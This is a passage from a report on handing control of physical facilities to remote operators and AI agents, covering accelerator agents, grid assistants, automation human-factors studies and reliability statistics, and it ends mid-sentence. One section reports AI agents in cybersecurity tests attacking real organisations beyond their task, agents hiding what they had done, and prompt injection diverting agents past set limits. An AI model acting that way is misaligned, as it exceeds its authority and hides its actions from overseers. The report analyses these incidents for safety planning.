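The operator seems to have approved the second program as a whole rather than command by command. With 30 points in each direction, the program would send about 60 gap settings to each device. An operator asked to approve every setting would probably soon stop reading them. But with a single approval, the operator has to find any mistake in newly written code before it runs. Aker BP could test Yggdrasil's automated sequences in a simulator first. The published account of the Berkeley experiment mentions no such test.

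The agent needed the operator's approval, and the control system applied the same safety limits to it as to a human operator. Osprey also lets a facility list the channels an agent may change and set a permitted range for each. The assistant is an additional way to use the control system, so the facility can withdraw it and keep operating.

Hellert and colleagues report that the agent cut preparation from several hours to a few minutes, which they describe as about a hundredfold improvement. That is probably an overestimate. If an expert would have needed three hours and the agent took three minutes, preparation was 60 times faster. The measurement itself took about an hour either way, so in that case the whole job would have fallen from four hours to a little over one.

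This was one demonstration, and physicists already expected the result. Hellert and colleagues do not report how often the agent chose a wrong channel or how often operators rejected its programs. A wrong channel could still produce a believable graph, so an owner would need those numbers before letting the agent act without approval.

The Advanced Light Source requires approval for every command that changes the accelerator, but Osprey lets operators adjust approval settings by typing a short command while the system is running. This is convenient for analysing old data, but the owner should restrict who can change the setting for commands to the machine. Relaxing it gives the agent more authority, so the change should have to pass a stage gate.

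### Tighter limits at Argonne

Several accelerators now use Osprey, including the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Staff there describe their experience in Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*. Most of their use is read-only. In one case, the agent searched two years of records for beam monitors that kept dropping out, separated brief glitches from real faults and identified the units most in need of repair. A system expert checked the procedure before the staff saved it for reuse.

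Some investigations fall between reading data and operating equipment. To find out why the beam was moving 60 times a second, the agent set up and triggered a fast recording of the magnets' power supplies, which meant sending a command, but only to a recorder. It found one supply with a much stronger 60-hertz signal than the others, and the staff scheduled an inspection.

Argonne gives the agent less freedom over commands that affect the beam than it had in the Berkeley experiment. For example, when the agent measures emittance, which describes how tightly packed the electron beam is, it chooses the configuration and starts an existing measurement routine, but does not write the steps that change the magnets. Du and colleagues consider this more robust wherever the facility already has a tested routine. The software also checks each command against a list of permitted channels and limits.

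The caution makes sense because every experimental station depends on the same accelerator. The accelerator's few million channels belong to one control system, which has no natural boundaries to confine an agent to one part. Osprey also cannot yet resolve conflicts between two agents trying to use the same subsystem. Du and colleagues say this has not been a practical problem while so few commands are allowed, but they expect to need a solution as more agents run at once.

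A single experimental station is easier to separate from the rest of a facility. At one of Argonne's X-ray microscopes, a user asked an AI agent to scan the area around the centre of a boundary in a sample. The agent found the boundary in an earlier image, calculated its centre and sent one scan command. It could choose where to scan, but the instrument's own software controlled the motors and detector. A wrong choice would probably have wasted a scan.

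*Lightfall*, a control system for similar stations, also lets an agent start a scan from a request in ordinary language. According to *Lightfall* (2026), the agent has no role in protecting people or equipment. The device controllers and separate radiation-safety systems block unsafe commands from either an agent or a person, providing independent protection as a float switch does on a water tank.

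### One approval for a series of experiments

The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) works in an automated laboratory, where an instrument analyses small samples taken from numbered wells on a plate. A person approves each campaign (a series of measurements) once. The approval fixes the aim, the method, the wells the agent may choose from, the amount to inject and the total budget.

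Within those limits, the agent can choose samples, analyse the results, repeat failed measurements and end the campaign without further approval. It cannot approve its own campaign, exceed the budget, delete records or alter the history of its actions.

People can withdraw the agent's permission to run experiments at any time, and the change takes effect before its next action. There is also a stop button, but it stops only the agent, so an injection that the instrument has already started continues. This probably matters little at a laboratory bench, but a plant's owner would need to know whether stopping the agent also stops the pump it has just started.

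*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes another agent, which writes and submits control programs for experiments on trapped ions, charged atoms held in place by electric fields. The agent can read the results, revise its program and try again. Riskier operations, such as restarting the main control device or erasing its configuration, need two-step confirmation, and the facility's separate authorization system provides a further check.

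### Six levels for running a power grid

German grid operators have a scale for discussing how much authority to give software. The engineering society VDE adapted it in 2020 from the levels used for self-driving cars. The table summarises the definitions and includes examples, both taken from VDE's *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung*.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
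|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Operators decide and send the commands themselves | Opening a switch from the control room |
| 1. Assistance | Software gives information or proposes actions, and operators decide | Suggesting how to relieve an overloaded line |
| 2. Partial automation | An operator starts a function, which then runs without further approval | A programmed series of switching steps |
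| 3. Conditional automation | A function starts by itself under conditions that an operator has defined | Cutting off some customers when the grid's frequency falls too low |
| 4. High automation | Software handles normal operation and common faults, and calls an operator for rare ones | None in use at the time |
| 5. Full automation | People set the goals and rules and start the system, but no operator is needed | None in use at the time |

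Levels 1 to 3 describe single functions, so one control room can have functions at several levels. Levels 4 and 5 describe the whole grid. VDE found that even the more advanced operators used only levels 0 to 3. *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung* (2024) reports that a team was already revising the scale.

The scale measures only automation, so level 0 already includes remote operation from a central control room.

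Language-model agents do not fit easily into level 3. A conventional function at that level carries out a known response when a known condition occurs. An agent might choose a response that no operator had considered. Both could start without asking, but an engineer could test the conventional function much more completely. An owner who approves an agent for level 3 should therefore also list the responses it may choose from.

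### Grid agents that read and prepare

GridCompanion, a control-room agent from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, stays at level 1. When an operator asks a question, it runs conventional analysis programs and presents the results. It helps investigate faults, check grid data and write reports. The institute's first announcement, *GridCompanion* (2025), promised that the agent would also recommend actions.

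Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *KI-Assistenz für die Netzleitwarte* (2026) describes an agent that has read-only access and leaves the operator responsible for every decision. The agent runs on the grid company's own computers and needs no internet connection, which keeps the data in the company and removes one route for an intruder. A wrong answer could still mislead an operator, as the display at Taum Sauk did.

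Three German grid operators began piloting GridCompanion in February 2026, according to Fraunhofer's *A Secure Energy Future*. Fraunhofer expected that the system could be supporting staff within one or two years. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) reported in July that the first applications were under way "in operational grid environments". That phrase may overstate the progress, since Munich's city utility, one of the pilot customers, uses GridCompanion on a local test platform, where its first task is to calculate how power flows through the grid.

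Fraunhofer offers other grid companies a staged introduction to the agent. It begins with a workshop to choose tasks, followed by tests on the institute's reference system and an assessment of the benefits and limits. The company would consider using the agent in its control room only after these stages. The published description gives no pass mark, so each company would have to decide how many wrong answers it could accept.

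Duke Energy's agents work much further from the live grid. They help with interconnection studies, which engineers run before a new power station connects to find out how it would affect the grid. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the agents, which prepare data and do parts of the analysis with the simulation software that Duke's engineers already use. The engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions, T&D World reports.

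AWS says the agents have cut data preparation at Duke from about two weeks to hours, though no independent measurement supports that figure. Preparation is only a small part of the connection process, which took a median of more than five years for US projects that began operating in 2025. The saving could still matter if it lets each engineer complete more studies, since AWS says there are too few qualified engineers.

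An error in a connection study could lead to an overloaded line years later, but engineers have time to find it. A control-room operator may have to act on GridCompanion's answer within minutes. GridCompanion's read-only access is therefore a sensible limit, though a planning agent may reasonably have more freedom. Haufe describes a pilot at another German grid company in which software requests missing documents by itself and copies information from them into the planning data. Staff check the results.

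None of these projects gives an agent write access to live grid equipment. The nearest example is an agent that relieves overloaded lines by rerouting power or adjusting transformers. Schäfer and Kummerow, of Fraunhofer, report that it did this consistently in several situations, but they tested it only on simulation models. Simulation is more useful for checking whether the chosen switch would solve the problem than for predicting what the agent would do if a real switch jammed or reported the wrong position.

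### When agents exceeded their authority

The best-documented cases in 2026 of agents exceeding their authority come from cybersecurity tests. None of the incidents below involved an agent controlling physical plant.

On 28 July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test. It had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge to solve, and some had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. The institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

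The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the agents did not have to break out of a closed system, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains. The test covered seven models, but 17 of the 19 actions came from runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8 per cent, would be a poor estimate for a different model doing routine work in a control room.

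AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier. At a physical facility, the delay in noticing may matter more than the time taken to respond, because damage can happen quickly. The bank at Taum Sauk, for example, gave way within minutes. Having someone who can stop an agent quickly is of little use unless someone is also watching for actions that should be stopped.

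Anthropic took longer to find one of its own cases, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. The company disclosed this in September, in a report that also covered three incidents it had first described in July. It had found those three by searching about 141,000 records of tests that might have involved internet access, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The logs helped Anthropic find the incidents afterwards but did not stop the agents at the time.

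METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, has published a broader collection called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Such behaviour has happened repeatedly, but the list cannot be used to estimate how common it is, because nobody has counted the uneventful uses in the same way.

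Text that an agent reads can also divert it from its task. Haufe cites a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that language models cannot reliably distinguish information in a document from instructions hidden there. Germany's cybersecurity agency has documented a case in which a system crossed a set limit because of this weakness. An accelerator agent that searches old logbooks could have the same problem. Argonne's list of permitted channels would still block commands to any other channel, but it would not block a harmful command within the limits for a permitted channel.

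## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Operators at the Advanced Light Source can stop using their AI agent and keep working with the control system they had before. Some of the other owners kept an equally easy way to go back, and some had no way to go back. The first table below shows what each owner moved and how it turned out. The second shows what happens or has happened when something fails. Neither table includes microreactors, because their developers are still waiting for licences.

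| Case | What moved | Who stayed on site | How the owner tested it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Clerk Maxwell Telescope | Night operation, to a town at sea level | Engineers, about four days a week | Mornings from 2013, then a third of nights for seven months in 2016 | In service since November 2019 |
| Ivar Aasen platform | The control room, to an office on land | A full crew, including former control-room operators | Two years of control from the platform, then day shifts on land | In service since January 2019 |
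| London City tower | The controllers, to a centre 115 km away | Airport staff but no controllers | Tests and live trials while the old tower was working | In service since January 2021 |
| Leesburg tower | The controllers' view, to screens on or just outside the airport | Controllers in a mobile tower during early tests | Comparison with the window view, live control with a backup, failure tests | Withdrawn in 2023 without design approval |
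| Taum Sauk reservoir | Starting and stopping the pumps, to another site | Nobody during the nightly filling | Staff put the backup probes in water but did not compare their height with the lowest wall | Overflow and breach in 2005 |
| Merrimack Valley gas network | Monitoring only, to a distant centre | Crews working on the pipes | The work plan left regulators measuring an abandoned pipe | Fires and explosions in 2018, one death |
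| Victorian Big Battery | Monitoring, to a control facility | Contractors | Commissioning tests were still under way | Fire in 2021, two units destroyed |
| Google data centres | Cooling settings, to software in the cloud | Data-centre operators | A period in which operators carried out the software's advice | In use at several sites by 2018 |
| Yokkaichi chemical plant | Two valves, to a learned controller | The plant's operators | Simulator, six months of advice, 35 days of direct control | In routine use for over four years |
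| Advanced Light Source | One measurement, to an AI agent | Control-room operators | One published demonstration | The measurement worked |

| Case | If the link or controller fails | Protection that does not need the operator | How people take control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Clerk Maxwell Telescope | The roof and doors close | Instruments that can warm up safely | Staff drive to the summit, which takes two hours |
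| Ivar Aasen platform | Field operators go to the platform's control room | Emergency shutdown system | An identical control room on board |
| London City tower | Controllers stop departures and turn arrivals away by radio | Nothing that can stop the traffic | The old tower, until the airport redevelops its site |
| Leesburg tower | As at London City | Nothing that could stop the traffic | A mobile tower |
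| Taum Sauk reservoir | The pumps kept running on false readings | Two probes, set too high | A remote stop command, used too late |
| Merrimack Valley gas network | The regulators opened wider | No adequate protection against high pressure | Someone had to shut the station by hand |
| Victorian Big Battery | The control facility received no alarm | A disconnecting device, turned off with the unit | Nobody knew there was a fault to respond to |
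| Google data centres | The old control rules take over | A local check on every command | Operators leave AI mode |
| Yokkaichi chemical plant | Operators return to ordinary control | Interlocks and emergency shutdown | Operators switch the software off |
| Advanced Light Source | The accelerator runs without the agent | Limits in the ordinary control system | Operators stop using the agent |

### Features of the transfers that worked

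Owners who succeeded usually kept the old way of running the facility available while they tried the new one. The James Clerk Maxwell Telescope (JCMT) kept its summit crew, and Yokkaichi kept its operators. Mistakes then did little harm, because someone who knew the job was there to correct them. Leesburg's controllers also had a staffed backup during the early tests, but the airport still lost its service because Saab could not document the design. UKIRT, the JCMT's neighbour, switched successfully in less than a year, though it relied on the JCMT's crew.

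The clearest difference is that in all three failures, nobody in charge had both an accurate reading and a command that would work. Taum Sauk's operators lacked the reading, the gas company's monitoring centre lacked the command, and the battery's control facility had no data from the unit that caught fire. Yet remote operators can sometimes manage without complete information. JCMT operators restart cooling machinery without knowing what is wrong with it, and Parsons and colleagues report that the telescope's most sensitive camera lost no extra observing time to remote operation in the first year. A wrong decision there would probably have let the camera warm up and lost some nights of observing.

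An owner learns more from checking whether one device protects against the actual danger, such as water going over the lowest part of a wall, than from counting the devices installed. The count would not have separated the successes from the failures in these cases. Taum Sauk had a backup and still failed, while London City has succeeded without any device that can hold an aircraft in the air.

The successful owners also did not always repair known faults first. The JCMT ran remotely with the overhaul of its roof and doors unfinished, much as AmerenUE ran Taum Sauk with loose sensor pipes. Both owners took a risk and only one had an accident, so a good outcome is poor evidence that the decision was sound.

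The successes and failures are also hard to compare directly, because the successes are mostly accounts of a transfer, while two of the three failures happened at facilities already in normal service, after equipment changes. Taum Sauk had been generating electricity for 41 years when AmerenUE replaced its level instruments, and just before that work it would probably have counted as a success. These two failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a gradual transfer prevents accidents. They better support treating a change to sensors or protection as a new stage, even if the operator's authority stays the same.

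Ten well-documented cases cannot give a failure rate. Owners and suppliers wrote most of the accounts of the successes, while outside investigators examined the failures, so faults in the successful systems are more likely to have gone unreported. The cases also leave out accidents that people on site failed to prevent, such as the one on Piper Alpha, which had its own control room and crew.

### How quickly a facility can reach a safe state

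Many of the differences in the second table arise because a telescope can close its roof and wait for days, while an airport cannot stop operating when aircraft are on approach. This is why the JCMT can leave its summit empty at night but a remote tower needs a controller on duty.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the same distinction in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wrote, the plant should do it automatically. Where the process has to be kept stable, the right response depends on how quickly it can fail. If the process can be left for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, they should not build the plant. For faults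 that develop at an intermediate speed, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.

An owner can check a proposed arrangement by comparing two times:

time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the safe state < time until harm

At Taum Sauk the operator could reach a safe state simply by stopping the pumps. But once water began to flow over the wall, at most eight minutes remained, and nobody noticed the overflow in that time. In the Merrimack Valley the centre noticed quickly, but at least half an hour passed before the station shut down. At the JCMT, fog can arrive long before a technician who is two hours away, so the roof has to close without one.

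Safe states also differ in their drawbacks and in how long they last. Shutting down a gas network leaves homes without heat, and on an oil platform the crew remain beside the shut-down plant.

The computers in a data centre keep producing heat, so the cooling cannot safely be turned off for long. Google's fallback was therefore a second controller that followed the old local rules. Other facilities that have to keep running need a similar fallback, which is often a person.

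### The tasks automation leaves to people

Bainbridge argued that designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can and leave the rest to those same operators. The remaining tasks tend to be the hardest, because the designers could not work out how to automate them. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over from an automated system requires practised manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. The process is also likely to be behaving abnormally when the operator has to take over, which calls for more skill than usual.

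Diagnosis depends on knowledge that people retain by using it. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would not have those skills. An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing recently. People who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act before learning this.

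Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Having operators record the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a slow leak, the controller may run the pump a little longer each day, and the level will look normal until the pump can no longer keep up. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes as well as high readings, and to fail in obvious ways.

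The operators may dislike the arrangement too. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators would switch the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She thought skill mattered to people partly because it assured them they could take over. Without that assurance, the job was boring but carried heavy responsibility.

### Experiments on supervising automation

Researchers have since tested part of this argument by giving people different amounts of automation and then making it fail. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis, co-written by three of them, that combined 18 experiments. More automation generally improved operators' routine performance and reduced their workload, but it also tended to leave them with a poorer grasp of the situation, and they performed worse after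 the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

The meta-analysis measured these relationships with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for manual performance after a failure. The second figure came from only nine experiments, five of which showed a decline. The negative correlation looked much stronger, at −0.90, when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. This matters for planning stages because it is the step from monitoring or diagnosis to advice. But the −0.90 figure appears to come from only two experiments, so it is a weak basis for deciding where to stop.

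Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. They doubted that results from students with a few hours' training would apply to professionals in complex plants. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported an experiment in which a computer helped licensed crews follow procedures in a full nuclear simulator, with different amounts of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

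Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the computer aid itself stops or gives bad advice, but in the experiment the aid kept working while a valve in the simulated plant stuck. A good aid might well help people deal with a stuck valve. They also objected that the test of situation awareness measured whether operators knew which readings were important, which a trained operator may know without knowing the current values. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less aware of what was happening.

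The objection about the valve seems the strongest. It means both results could be right, since automation can help with a fault in the plant and still leave people unable to respond well when the automation itself fails. But Wickens and colleagues accept that there was little evidence from professionals in realistic settings, and that the question remains open for complex plants.

An older experiment came closer to a full handover. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 2009 simulator study in which automation took a nuclear plant from cold start-up to half power and operators helped when something failed. Experts searched the results for moments when the operators had lost track of what was happening, and examined 17 probable cases. The expected decline in performance did not appear. However, the level of automation was high throughout, so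 the study did not compare these operators with crews who did more of the work themselves.

Recent work from other fields tends to support Bainbridge. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand and overestimated how ready they were to respond. If control-room operators also overestimate their readiness, an owner cannot rely on asking them whether they could take over. But driving is a much faster task than running most plants, and drivers have far less training than reactor crews.

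Experiments like these are too short to show whether skills fade over months or years. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) collects the longer-term evidence. After doctors at several hospitals began using AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies, the share of their procedures without AI in which they found one fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to a study published in 2025. The hospitals did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort might explain some of the fall. In simulator studies, airline pilots retained hands-on control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This suggests that plant operators may lose the ability to diagnose problems before the ability to work the controls.

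### Keeping a way back

An owner can reverse a transfer most easily on its first day, while the old crew and control room are still there. Over the following years, experienced people retire or take other jobs, and the new staff have never run the plant on site. The owner may also stop maintaining the local controls, or sell the space they occupy, so that returning to on-site control would require a new building as well as new staff.

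*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the loss of skill as a vicious cycle. People become less able to take over from the machine over time, which gives the owner another reason to leave the work to it, and people then get even less practice.

Gan and Gan show how this can happen even if the owner expects it. They model an organisation that uses an automatic checker to find errors and pays to keep its staff in practice. A better checker reduces what human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on practice. In their worked example, the best checker raises detection in normal times from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent. When that checker first fails, the staff catch 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent at an organisation with a weaker checker. The percentages come from assumed values, so they show that the effect is possible but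 not how large it would be at a real plant.

The same model shows why a promise to retrain people later is not enough. Suppose the owner needs one unit of skill at all times, staff lose 10 per cent of it each month, and new training takes four months to have any effect. The existing skill has to survive three monthly losses before the training helps, so the owner must start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 units.

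In rough terms, a plant that needs ten capable operators in an emergency would need about fourteen now.

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed US reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming it. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. These rules are easy to check but do not measure skill, so reactor operators also take an operating test every year. The US transport department's inspector general found in 2016 that the FAA could not easily determine how often pilots flew by hand.

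Operators of a remote or automated facility can practise most directly by running it the old way from time to time. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. At Ivar Aasen the equivalent could be a day of control from the platform, which would also show whether the local screens still worked and matched the ones on land. Where manual running is too risky or expensive, a simulator can replace some of it. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems.

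The owner should test people with the automation switched off, because their results with it on will not reveal a loss of skill. The test has to include noticing the fault, since an operator who knows when a drill will start is already paying attention. If the fallback depends on a technician reaching the site, the test also has to include the journey.

A facility that can stop safely with little disruption can rely on operators who have had less practice at taking over, because they can stop whenever they are in doubt. In Gan and Gan's example, letting staff raise false alarms in 20 per cent of cases instead of 5 raises their detection rate after the checker fails from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, with no extra training. A telescope operator can accept more false alarms and lose some observing time, but a tower controller who turned away aircraft at every doubt would create extra traffic for other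 controllers.

Keeping people and equipment ready for manual operation costs money every year, and an owner who can put the facility in a safe state at little cost may reasonably decide to stop maintaining that readiness. At a facility that has to keep running, dismissing the last people who can operate it by hand needs its own stage gate, even if the remote or automatic system is given no additional control when they leave.

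## How much safe operation justifies the next stage

Owners usually cite a long period without accidents when they want to dismiss the last people who can run a facility by hand, or to let its software control another valve. Such a period is weaker evidence of safety than most people expect, as a short calculation shows.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and a failure is equally likely in every hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λt). The higher the rate, the luckier a clean record would have to be. To find the rate at which such luck would have only a 5 per cent chance, set

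e^(−λt) = 0.05, which gives λ = 2.996/t ≈ 3/t.

After a time t of operation without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/t. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the clean record alone cannot show that.

After one year without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is three a year. To show that the rate is below one failure in 10,000 hours, the owner needs 30,000 failure-free hours, or almost three and a half years of continuous running. Ten plants could collect those hours in about four months, provided they are alike and run in similar conditions.

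By this measure, the learned controller's 35 days of direct control at Yokkaichi could not rule out a failure rate of one every 12 days. At Leesburg, 3,000 hours of regular service could not rule out a rate of one every 1,000 hours, even for a kind of failure that never occurred there.

The owner of equipment that has to act only occasionally should count demands, the occasions when it was needed, instead of hours. After *n* successful demands the bound is about 3/n, so showing a failure probability below 1 in 100 takes about 300 successes. The approximation is rough for only ten high-level events, as in the stage gate for the pump's software. The exact bound is then 26 per cent, which means that software that handled all ten correctly might still get about one in four wrong.

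Good systems will also often fail this test. A system that averages one failure in 30,000 hours is three times better than the target of one in 10,000, yet it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure. If it fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/t, and the owner needs about 47,000 hours in total. The owner should decide before the trial whether one failure will end it or extend it, because after a failure they may be tempted to explain it away.

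### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli applied similar arithmetic to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and a single failure would still be weak evidence of the rate.

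Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command-and-control system whose engineers kept testing and repairing it. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so the remaining ones cause failures less often and take longer to find. In some large systems the paper cites, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

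Slow systems are an exception if testers can run them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that meeting their target would take over a million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but about 16 months for one that receives a single input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to test than this, and that someone also has to check whether each answer was right. Still, a simulator could put pump software through many years of decisions in a few weeks, although the value of the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

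Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the system. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After one clean year, the chance that the next year will also be clean is therefore 50 per cent. The chance is 92 per cent for the next month and 9 per cent for the next ten years. It is at least 95 per cent only for the next 19 days.

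Success on earlier projects adds only a little evidence that the next will succeed. If an owner has completed *n* similar transfers, all successfully, and had no opinion about the chance of success beforehand, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the probability is 6/7, or about 86%. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software projects are usually similar enough to justify even this estimate.

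Regulators have dealt with the gap in different ways. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western aviation regulators accept evidence of careful development in place of statistical proof that design faults are rare. Britain's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good production as well as independent checks, including statistical testing. It can ask for this because each system it assesses is usually one of several layers of protection, so none has to be extremely reliable alone. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

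### Building on modest confidence

Owners usually switch a system on only after design documents, tests and experience with similar equipment have given them some confidence in it. Bishop and colleagues show how to combine this initial confidence with a period of safe operation, using self-driving vehicles as their example.

Let *p* be the probability, judged before operation starts, that the system has no dangerous design fault. If it does have one, it fails with some unknown probability *q* on each demand. After *n* demands without failure, the probability of *m* more is

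[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n].

The denominator is the probability of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the probability of that record followed by another clean period. Nobody knows *q*, so Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use the value that gives the worst result. That value is in the middle of the range, because a fault that causes frequent failures would already have shown itself, and one that almost never causes a failure will probably stay hidden during the next period too.

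Suppose an owner is 90 per cent confident that a controller has no dangerous fault, and the controller has handled 100 demands safely. For the next 500 demands, the worst value of *q* is about 0.0037, or one failure in 270 demands. The numerator is then 0.911 and the denominator 0.969, so the owner can be 94 per cent confident that none of those 500 demands will end in failure. If the next stage covers only 100 demands, the owner can be 97 per cent confident.

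The table, drawn from figures in Bishop and colleagues' paper, gives the initial confidence an owner needs.

| Length of the next period, compared with the safe period so far | To be 90% sure of no failure | To be 95% sure | To be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| A hundred times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An owner who is 92 per cent confident at the start and wants 95 per cent confidence in each extension can extend operation by five months after one safe month. If those five months are also safe, the six-month record supports another thirty. Bishop and colleagues call this process bootstrapping.

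The calculation does not justify the first month, because before there is any record, the worst-case confidence is only the initial 92 per cent, which is below the owner's standard. The first stage therefore needs another safeguard, such as an operator beside the stop button or a protection device that has passed its tests.

The result also depends heavily on the owner's initial confidence. After one clean year, an owner who began with no opinion can be 95 per cent confident of another 19 days of safe operation. For an owner who began with 50 per cent confidence, the period is 73 days, and for one who began with 92 per cent, it is five years. Because the record is the same in all three cases, an owner who wants a long extension has to justify the initial confidence, and a regulator should examine it at least as closely as the record.

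Initial confidence can be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues note that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), the same researchers add the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

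The method suits simple equipment best. Bishop and colleagues think a vehicle doing a limited task in a mine or factory could plausibly have a simple safety monitor with no dangerous faults. They do not expect this of complex machine-learning systems, whose owners might claim only that the failure probability is probably below some small limit, such as 1 in 1,000. The predicted failure probability then never falls below 1 in 1,000, even after a million safe demands, unless the owner finds other evidence for a lower limit.

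A single failure also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault and reduces *p* to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because when a supposedly faultless product fails, its owner normally takes it out of service until someone finds the cause.

The extension is measured in total operating time across all sites, so an owner who adds sites uses it up sooner. Permission for five years at one site lasts one year at five sites. If the number of sites grows at a steady rate from zero, an extension that allows five times as much further operation as the system has already completed will last only about one and a half times the calendar time it has already run.

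### Independent protection and shared causes

Very low accident rates become easier to support when something besides the operator can prevent the accident. Suppose the pump's software lets the water rise dangerously high once a year, and the float switch fails to stop the motor once in 100 demands. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the accident rate is

1 per year × 1/100 = 0.01 per year,

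or one accident in 100 years. The owner would need 300 clean years to demonstrate that rate directly. But three years without a dangerous level would support the figure for the software, and 300 successful tests would support the one for the switch. Each result has 95 per cent confidence, so the owner can have at least 90 per cent confidence in both together. Someone could carry out the switch tests in a few weeks, though some should follow months of disuse, in case the float sticks when nothing has moved it for a long time.

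Now suppose that in 5 per cent of the dangerous demands, whatever misled the software also disables the switch. Ice might block both the gauge and the float. The accident rate becomes

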